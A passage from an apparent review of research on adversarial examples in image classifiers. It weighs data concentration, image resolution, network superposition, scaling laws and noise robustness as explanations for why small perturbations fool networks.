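Any photographs should show such an increase. At higher resolutions, neighbouring pixels are more alike, so images vary very little in many directions. Copying pixels is the extreme case, because it leaves some directions with no variation and reduces the volume to zero. But copying pixels does not change the limit on robustness relative to the size of the image, as the enlarged digits showed. A higher λ is therefore not evidence that robust classification becomes easier.

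A shortage of images is a more serious problem, because the box has no width in some directions, and therefore zero volume, unless a class has more images than dimensions. The seed classes have only 300 photographs each, so the researchers made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They describe this as a numerical device, not an attempt to sample the true distribution. Rotations may make the box wider than the class, while 300 originals surely miss much of the variety among real seeds, which makes the box too narrow.

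Even 30,000 independent images would be few in 27,648 dimensions, so some directions would appear to have almost no variation just by chance. For independent Gaussian noise, this effect alone would raise λ by about 0.4 between 32 × 32 and 96 × 96 pixels. The measured increases were between 1.4 and 2.1, so chance probably accounts for only part of them.

A box that contains every image in a sample may also miss much of the class. With 30,000 independent images, a new one has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of falling outside the range along any given component. Over 27,648 components, it would probably fall outside the range on at least one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call their estimate conservative because the box includes even the most extreme images, but it is only guaranteed to include those in their sample. Making the box twice as wide in every direction would lower λ by 0.69. The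 seeds at 32 × 32 pixels would then have a λ of 0.11, still far too high for the cube theorem.

The box can also be much larger than the set it surrounds. If a class were spread evenly over the cube, a box around 30,000 of its images would have sides of about 2.3, because the principal components run at an angle to the cube and the box sticks out of it. The box would give a λ of about −0.8, although the class's true volume is 1. This error makes classes look less localized than they are.

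Another kind of measurement also points to strong localization. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* estimates how many dimensions the images in a class effectively use. One measure, the participation ratio, comes from the variances along the principal components:

(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

The effective number of dimensions equals 3,072 if CIFAR-10 images vary equally in every direction and 1 if they vary in only one. For the images in a CIFAR-10 class, it is about 10. A method based on the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours gives about 20. For ImageNet classes, the estimate is also roughly 20, out of 150,528 dimensions.

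When the participation ratio is 10, a few directions account for most of the variation, but the others may still have a little, so the images need not lie exactly on a ten-dimensional surface. These numbers cannot be converted into volumes, but calculating them does not require thousands of altered copies of each photograph, so they are a useful check on the box method.

### Larger images, smaller attacks

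If the cube theorem explained real adversarial examples, classes this strongly localized should be hard to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this in practice by training 192 networks, each on images of a single size. They used four architectures, four resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and the three datasets. For each combination, they trained one network without a defence, one with adversarial training, and two that clean up the image first, one by JPEG compression and the other by removing noise.

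They attacked each network by changing an image in small steps until its label changed, adjusting the attack to keep the total change small. They then recorded the mean squared change that was enough to fool the network on 90 per cent of the images it had originally labelled correctly. A higher number means a more robust network. For ResNet50, a standard image network, the results on Food-30 were as follows:

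| Resolution | No defence | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 128 × 128 | 4.86 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 256 × 256 | 2.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.65 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 400 × 400 | 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ |

Adversarial training made ResNet50 much more robust at every resolution, but attacks still needed only about one-sixth as much distortion at 400 × 400 pixels as at 64 × 64. On Food-30, the required distortion fell with every increase in resolution for all 16 combinations of architecture and defence. The same was true on ResynthDB with two small exceptions, both involving MobileNet, a small network. Attacks on MobileNet with JPEG compression needed slightly more distortion at 128 × 128 than at 64 × 64, and undefended MobileNet was about equally vulnerable at 256 × 256 and 400 × 400.

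The required distortion fell most on ResynthDB. For the most robust network at each resolution, it was more than 20 times smaller on the largest images than on the smallest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect may be stronger when a task depends on weaker cues, such as the faint traces that distinguish one image generator from another.

Attacks that aim for a particular wrong label followed the same pattern. On Food-30, they needed 3.6 times as much distortion as other attacks at 64 × 64 pixels and 2.6 times as much at 400 × 400. The researchers also proved that this difference vanishes in very high dimensions, but their theorem assumes a moderate peak density, and their volume estimates contradict that assumption.

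Whether larger images are easier to attack depends on how one measures the change to the image. For the adversarially trained ResNet50, the ℓ2 length of the change rose from about 2.0 to 5.2 as the images became 6.25 times as wide. The ℓ2 length of the images themselves grew about 6.25 times, so the change shrank by more than half relative to the image. The mean squared change is the fairer comparison because it accounts for image size.

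### Whether the data or the networks are responsible

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether this trend comes from the geometry of the data or from the networks. The geometry does not seem to make the trend inevitable, because a classifier for large images can average each block of pixels and then apply a robust small-image classifier, as with the enlarged digits. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so an attacker needs at least as much distortion per value on the large image as on the small one.

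For example, one could average each 4 × 4 block of a 256 × 256 food photograph and give the result to the ResNet50 adversarially trained on 64 × 64 images. If the averaged photographs resemble its training images, the combined system should require a mean squared change of at least about 3.16 × 10⁻⁴. The network trained directly on 256 × 256 images required only 8.65 × 10⁻⁵. The combined system would lose any accuracy that depends on fine detail, but the best possible robust accuracy is at least as high at 256 × 256 as at 64 × 64.

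Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues had already argued in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) that "data might be the wrong culprit". They expected higher resolution to help because it makes neighbouring pixels more alike, and they looked for the cause of adversarial vulnerability in the networks.

Their explanation starts with a single artificial neuron that adds up d input values, each multiplied by a weight. Before training, researchers usually give the weights random values with a magnitude of about 1/√d, so that the positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the output stays about the same size regardless of the number of inputs. An attacker can prevent this cancellation by raising every input with a positive weight and lowering every input with a negative one. If each value changes by ε, the output changes by about d × ε/√d, or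 ε√d, so the same change per value has a greater effect on a larger image.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth occurs in many kinds of deep network before training, almost regardless of how the layers connect. If training left this growth unchanged, the required mean squared change would be inversely proportional to the number of values, so it would fall 39-fold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. On Food-30, the measured fall was 28-fold for the undefended MobileNet and 8-fold for the undefended ResNet50. On ResynthDB, it was more than 130-fold for ResNet50. The theory predicts the direction of the trend but not its size, and its proofs do not cover networks with shortcuts between layers, such as ResNet50.

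One of the four architectures is also hard to fit into this explanation. It uses an image encoder called CLIP, which first resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels, so the encoder always processes the same number of values. Yet the distortion needed to fool the undefended version on Food-30 fell from 3.99 × 10⁻⁶ at 64 × 64 pixels to 6.12 × 10⁻⁷ at 400 × 400. This may be partly because the attacker can change more values in the larger image.

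Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested their theory by copying pixels to enlarge CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels on each side. For every size, they trained networks with similar structure and the same number of parameters. After ordinary training, accuracy was the same at every size, but vulnerability grew roughly in proportion to √d. Copying pixels does not change the limit on robustness for a given change per value, so the networks or their training must be responsible for the growth in this experiment.

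Adversarial training weakened the effect. With enough of it, vulnerability no longer depended on image size, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

In another experiment, the researchers used about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, at 256 × 256 pixels and in shrunken versions. Larger images again made networks more vulnerable when they were trained without strong adversarial training. The added detail helped networks that did have it, which achieved a better combination of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones. However, the attacks in both experiments were very weak, changing each value by at most 0.08 per cent of its range, about a fortieth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

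## How far trained classifiers fall below the measured limits, and why

Comparing a classifier with the measured regions at a fixed image size is a way to check how much of its vulnerability comes from concentration. The comparison is fair only if the region and the classifier have about the same error rate before perturbation and are tested with the same perturbation limit in the same norm. Mahloujifar and colleagues compared three published classifiers with regions of similar size. Madry and colleagues had produced two of them by adversarial training, now the dominant defence, and Schott and colleagues had designed the third to resist ℓ2 attacks on MNIST.

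Other figures allow two more comparisons. Prescott and colleagues found a half-space that holds slightly more of MNIST than the MNIST classifier of Madry and colleagues gets wrong. Another of their half-spaces holds 5.22 per cent of CIFAR-10. By coincidence, that is exactly the risk of an ordinary network, called WideResNet-28-10, that appears in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. All figures are in per cent:

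| Data and budget | Classifier | Its risk → adversarial risk | Measured region → its expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Madry and colleagues | 1.20 → 10.70 | Boxes: 1.35 → 8.28 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Madry and colleagues | 1.20 → 10.70 | Half-space: 1.25 → 1.75 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | Schott and colleagues | 1.00 → 20.00 | Balls: 1.08 → 2.12 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Madry and colleagues | 12.70 → 52.96 | Boxes: 14.22 → 29.21 |
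| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 5.22 → 100 | Half-space: 5.22 → 6.28 |

The second row shows that an MNIST classifier with 1.2 per cent risk could be at least 98.25 per cent robust, while the trained classifier reached 89.3 per cent. Mahloujifar and colleagues had concluded from the first row that this classifier was already close to the best possible robustness. The gap had looked small because the box method overestimated how far the best region must expand.

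Prescott and colleagues set α at 5 per cent, but the CIFAR-10 classifier of Madry and colleagues errs on 12.7 per cent of images, so there is still no half-space with a matching error rate to compare it with. A proper comparison would need a new search with α at 12.7 per cent and a measurement on held-out images. A half-space that depends on one Gaussian pixel value with a standard deviation of 0.25 would grow from 12.7 to about 15.5 per cent, so the box figure of 29.21 per cent is probably far too high here as well.

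Weak attacks and imperfect searches for regions both make these gaps look smaller than they are. The difference between the two definitions of an attack is harder to correct for, especially on MNIST, where truth proximity fails for about a fifth of digits at a budget of 0.3.

### The most robust classifiers in 2026

In July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench at 8/255 correctly labelled 93.6 per cent of unchanged images and 75.28 per cent under attack (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). RobustBench scores classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The 98 classifiers Bunzel counted in this category had an average robust accuracy of 53.4 per cent.

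The leading classifier uses a method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training. For each channel of the network's internal values, the method records the mean and standard deviation over the training images. It then replaces any value close to the mean with the mean itself, which blocks small variations that an attacker could exploit.

The leading classifier has a risk of 6.4 per cent. For classifiers with about 8 per cent risk, Zhang and Evans put the half-space limit on robust accuracy at about 90 per cent, and the limit can only be higher for a classifier with lower risk. Attacks lower the leading classifier's accuracy by 18 percentage points, of which concentration can account for about two. Even the label-aware limit of about 82 per cent is well above its robust accuracy.

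The ℓ2 results are similar. The 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers that Bunzel lists for a budget of 0.5 average 91.8 per cent accuracy, which falls to 76.4 per cent under attack. The region of balls that Mahloujifar and colleagues found grows by only 0.7 percentage points at almost the same budget.

On photographs, the most accurate classifiers are not the most robust. The leading robust classifier is 5.9 points less accurate on unchanged images than the best ordinary one. The ordinary WideResNet-28-10 in the table is also more accurate than the leading robust classifier, but its robust accuracy is zero. If concentration were the main obstacle, classifiers would become more robust mostly by making fewer errors, as they did on the concentric spheres. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that such a trade-off between accuracy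 and robustness does not contradict the concentration theorems. Classifiers may be too far from the theoretical limits for those limits to matter.

### Attacks that change the right answer

Some of the remaining failures may be unavoidable under the usual scoring, because the attack changes what the image shows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined this with a CIFAR-10 network that had set a record of 73.71 per cent robust accuracy. AutoAttack had fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label the attacked versions.

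The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four people gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some were too ambiguous to recognise. In 39 per cent of the invalid images, the attack had produced a convincing picture of something else, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

If the three raters had correctly labelled every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set would have been 90.46 per cent. This figure does not measure human robustness, because the attack targeted the network, not the raters. Three raters is also a very small sample, and all of them worked on the study.

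Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49 per cent. This figure may be too high, because a different change to the same photograph might have fooled the network without altering what people see. The network still failed on 1,902 valid images. It mislabelled 632 test images even without an attack, so at least 1,270 failures, or 12.7 per cent of the test set, come from neither ordinary errors nor invalid images. Concentration could account for only a small part of these.

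Invalid images violate truth proximity, and they make published robust accuracies lower than they would be under the error-region definition. Truth proximity is therefore a less safe assumption on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 than the small budget suggests, at least for attacks on highly robust networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones did.

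### Too little data or computation

A robust classifier can exist without being learnable from the available data in a reasonable time. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* describes a theorem by Schmidt and colleagues that, for data forming Gaussian clouds in n dimensions, the number of examples needed to learn a robust classifier can grow at least as fast as √n, even when ordinary learning needs far fewer. This is compatible with Hanneke and Shaeiri's guarantee that robust learning needs at most a constant factor more data than ordinary learning, because their guarantee concerns the hardest distribution for each kind of learning.

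Experiments support the idea that more data and computation improve robustness. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a small network, ResNet18, reached 50.45 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after a fast form of adversarial training. The record network of Bartoldson and colleagues scored 23 points higher. It was much larger and was trained on hundreds of millions of images, most of them made by image generators. A smaller network trained only on generated images reached 71.7 per cent.

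To predict how far this could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on generated datasets of up to 100 million images. They fitted the loss on attacked test images with the formula

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + L₀

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but the floor L₀ remains. Higher-quality generated images lower the floor. It was 0.56 for one of the best generators, and the researchers estimated it would be 0.48 for a perfect one.

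The formula implies that robust accuracy will level off at around 90 per cent. Even getting close to that would take an impractical amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching the people in their study would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available at the time. Their record network used a little over 10²¹ operations.

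The predicted ceiling happens to be close to the half-space limit for classifiers with 8 per cent risk. The half-space limit is near 90 per cent mainly because it assumes an 8 per cent error rate, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues attribute their ceiling to invalid images, an explanation consistent with the human score of 90.46 per cent.

The formula is good evidence that this training method would need vastly more data and computation, but much weaker evidence about other methods. It extrapolates over about nine orders of magnitude, and every network used to fit it had the same basic design and nearly the same training recipe. The leading MeanSparse classifier uses a network of the same size as the record-holding one and scores 1.6 points higher, with almost the same accuracy on unchanged images. This modest gain came from a change in method after training, not from a larger network.

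A shortage of data also does not explain why networks' errors lie so close to almost every image. Any learner trained on too few examples makes errors, but they need not be that close.

### Concentration in the weights

Other explanations concern the network. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues traced the greater vulnerability of larger images to the way neurons add up many inputs. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* reaches a related conclusion by applying the sphere theorem's kind of geometry to random weights instead of random images.

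The proof fixes one input x and considers a network with random weights that gives a single number, whose sign is the label. The input consists of a list of positions, each with d values, such as the colour values of a pixel. The argument has four steps:

1. The first layer's weights are equally likely to point in any direction. Rotating the weights therefore gives an equally likely network, and it has the same effect on the output as rotating the input the opposite way at every position.
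2. Each activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's sum into its output, is symmetric, so reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the network's output. Among all the rotated copies of x, at least half therefore give an output of zero or more, and at least half give an output of zero or less.
3. Rotations in many dimensions are highly concentrated. Expanding either half by a small distance covers almost all rotations.
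4. Since x is no more special to a random network than any of its rotated copies, x itself is very likely to be close to a copy with the opposite label.

This argument assumes nothing about how images are distributed, so low concentration in CIFAR-10 does not count against it. A second theorem covers networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero and are common in practice.

The guaranteed distance is still much larger than the changes that fool real networks. If every neuron in the first layer takes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image as input, the first theorem guarantees with 95 per cent probability that a change of about 20 per cent of the image's length can reverse the label. A grey image with every value at one half has a length of 27.7, so the change could be as long as 5.4, more than ten times the usual ℓ2 budget. If each position is a single colour pixel, d is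 only 3, which is too small for a useful guarantee, so each position must stand for a larger patch of the image.

The more serious limitation is that the networks are untrained. Training fits the weights to the data, so they no longer point in random directions. According to the paper, other researchers have proved that adversarial examples exist for some trained two-layer networks. For deeper networks, the theorem makes it plausible that training starts from a vulnerable network, but it does not prove that ordinary training preserves the vulnerability.

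### Features that share directions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in how trained networks store information. Many researchers think of a network's internal state as a sum of features, each with its own direction. One feature might represent fur and another wheels. A layer with 500 neurons can have at most 500 directions at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from most images, the network can store many more than 500 by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

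Activating one feature also slightly activates the features that overlap with it, which causes interference. On ordinary images few features are active at once, so the interference is small, but an attacker can activate many features together. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a "wheel" feature by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the apparent strength of "wheel", ten times as much as raising "wheel" itself by 0.1. The attacker can repeat this in every layer.

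Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small artificial networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data leads these networks to store more of them in superposition. As superposition increased, the networks generally became more vulnerable to adversarial examples. The main exception was that vulnerability dipped when features shared directions in opposite pairs.

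In these artificial networks, superposition affected robustness, and training for robustness also affected superposition. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and the average interference between features was about twice as high in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

For real networks, they could test only the second direction, since nobody has a method for changing superposition directly. They used ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different sizes. They trained sparse autoencoders on each network to reconstruct its internal values from a small number of features. Reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust networks, as expected if those networks had less superposition.

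Reconstruction error measures superposition only indirectly, though. It might also fall for another reason, although Gorton and Lewis could think of none. If the internal values of robust networks vary in fewer directions, a small number of features could describe them more accurately even if those features overlap just as much. The artificial networks reconstruct their inputs instead of classifying images, and some were more robust than expected from their level of superposition. The experiments make it credible that superposition contributes to adversarial examples, but they don't measure how much of the gap on CIFAR-10 it explains.

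### Inputs that a network confidently labels "cat"

Networks must also label inputs that look nothing like photographs. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* takes all the inputs that a network assigns to a given class with a probability above 0.9 and measures how widely they spread. For an ordinary network, many of these inputs look like random noise.

The researchers sampled the region by starting from random noise and changing it in small steps until the network's probability for the class exceeded 0.9. They then calculated the resulting images' participation ratio, or effective number of dimensions. The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a typical class and the ordinary WideResNet-28-10, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class.

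They argue that this makes adversarial examples hard to avoid. A random point in a 3,072-dimensional cube can be separated from a flat d-dimensional surface in 3,072 − d directions. In a simplified model, each of these directions adds an average of one sixth to the squared distance between the point and the surface. The expected squared distance is therefore about 500 for a surface with few dimensions, nearly the same as between two random points. It is only about 50 for a solid shape that extends in all 3,072 dimensions and is similar in size to the region where an ordinary network is confident.

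If this account is right, more robust networks should have confident regions with fewer dimensions. This pattern held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The participation ratio fell to about 250 for the most robust networks, still about 25 times that of real images. As the ratio fell, it took a larger change to make a network confidently classify random noise as a "cat" or "truck". For one network with 71 per cent robust accuracy, some samples from the regions with the fewest dimensions were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

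Networks trained on ImageNet followed the same trend. CLIP, which matches images with text, had a participation ratio above 135,000 out of 150,528 for phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom", and about the same ratio for a string of random letters.

This account is consistent with the low concentration of real images, because it concerns inputs that the image distribution almost never produces. But the evidence for a causal link is weak. No network was trained specifically to shrink its confident regions, so the comparison gives only a correlation.

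Part of the result also comes from the sampling method. The samples start as random noise, which varies almost equally in all 3,072 dimensions. If a tiny change is enough to make a network confidently classify noise as "cat", the samples remain nearly random noise and their participation ratio stays close to 3,072. The high ratio may therefore be a consequence of the network's vulnerability near noise rather than the cause of it.

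The fixed threshold of 90 per cent could also make a robust network's regions look smaller. Robust networks typically assign a probability of only 60 to 70 per cent to the right class on test images they label correctly, while ordinary networks often assign 95 per cent or more. The threshold therefore selects unusually extreme inputs for a robust network and fairly typical ones for an ordinary network.

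Robust accuracy also does not logically require the confident regions to be small. It depends only on inputs near test photographs, so a classifier could be robust there and still confidently label distant noise "cat". However, the paper reports that, across networks, the distance from noise to a confident region closely tracks the distance from real photographs to one. Ordinary training may therefore link robustness to region size, though a different method could separate them.

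### Noise around a single image

The strongest remaining case for geometry starts from one image at a time. Ford and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every value in an image x. The noisy copies follow a Gaussian distribution centred on x, so the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to them exactly, however the original photographs are distributed. If a classifier errs on a share p of the copies, where p is below one half, then at least half of all the copies are within a distance of

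−σΦ⁻¹(p)

of an error.

If a classifier errs on 1 per cent of noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image, made with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, then at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of an error, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. A typical copy is about 24 times as far from the original image, at a distance of 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54.

The inequality applies to the noisy copies, but people usually care about the original image. If the errors fill a half-space, the original is also exactly 0.23 from the nearest error, but if they form another shape, it can be much farther away. For example, a classifier could misclassify only the 1 per cent of copies farthest from the original. The nearest error would then be about 5.7 from the original, although a typical noisy copy would be within 0.2 of an error.

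Ford and colleagues tested whether real networks resemble the half-space. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1 per cent of the noisy copies, and used an attack to search for the error nearest the original. They tested ordinary networks and networks trained on noisy images, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. For most images, the nearest error found was about as far away as the half-space predicts. The adversarially trained network departed most from this prediction, and its errors were farther away.

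The match is looser for some individual images. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, a network labelled 0.1 per cent of noisy copies "miniature poodle" when σ was 0.08. The half-space model predicts an error at a distance of 0.246 from the photograph, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong label found another error at 0.024.

The researchers also measured the distance from noisy copies to the nearest error, the quantity the theorem limits. For all five networks, this distance was already close to that limit. On noisy images, these networks could become much more robust only by making fewer errors, as Gilmer and colleagues had found for points on a sphere.

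The dataset measurements do not weaken this result, because they concern the distribution of photographs rather than independent noise around a single photograph. A classifier can make few errors on clean photographs and many on noisy ones, and the errors on noisy copies can also lie close to the clean photographs.

This does not make adversarial examples inevitable, since a better classifier could err less often in noise, but its error rate would have to be extremely low. If the errors filled a half-space and the Gaussian noise had σ = 0.1, keeping the nearest error at least 0.5 from the original image would require an error rate of at most Φ(−5), or about three in ten million.

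Trained networks fall far short of that. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15, it labelled 99.9 per cent of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5 per cent of noisy test images. An ordinary network labelled 95 per cent of clean test images correctly. A shortage of training data would produce a similar failure on new noisy images, so the geometric and data accounts may describe two parts of the same problem.

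Classifiers that make fewer errors in noise usually also resist attacks better. Adversarial training improved accuracy in noise on CIFAR-10, and training on noise made networks moderately more robust to attacks. Several published defences that other researchers later broke had not improved accuracy in noise at all. An exception is the adversarially trained MNIST network of Madry and colleagues, which resists small changes much better than an ordinary network but does no better in noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the set of images it misclassifies, which does not resemble a half-space.
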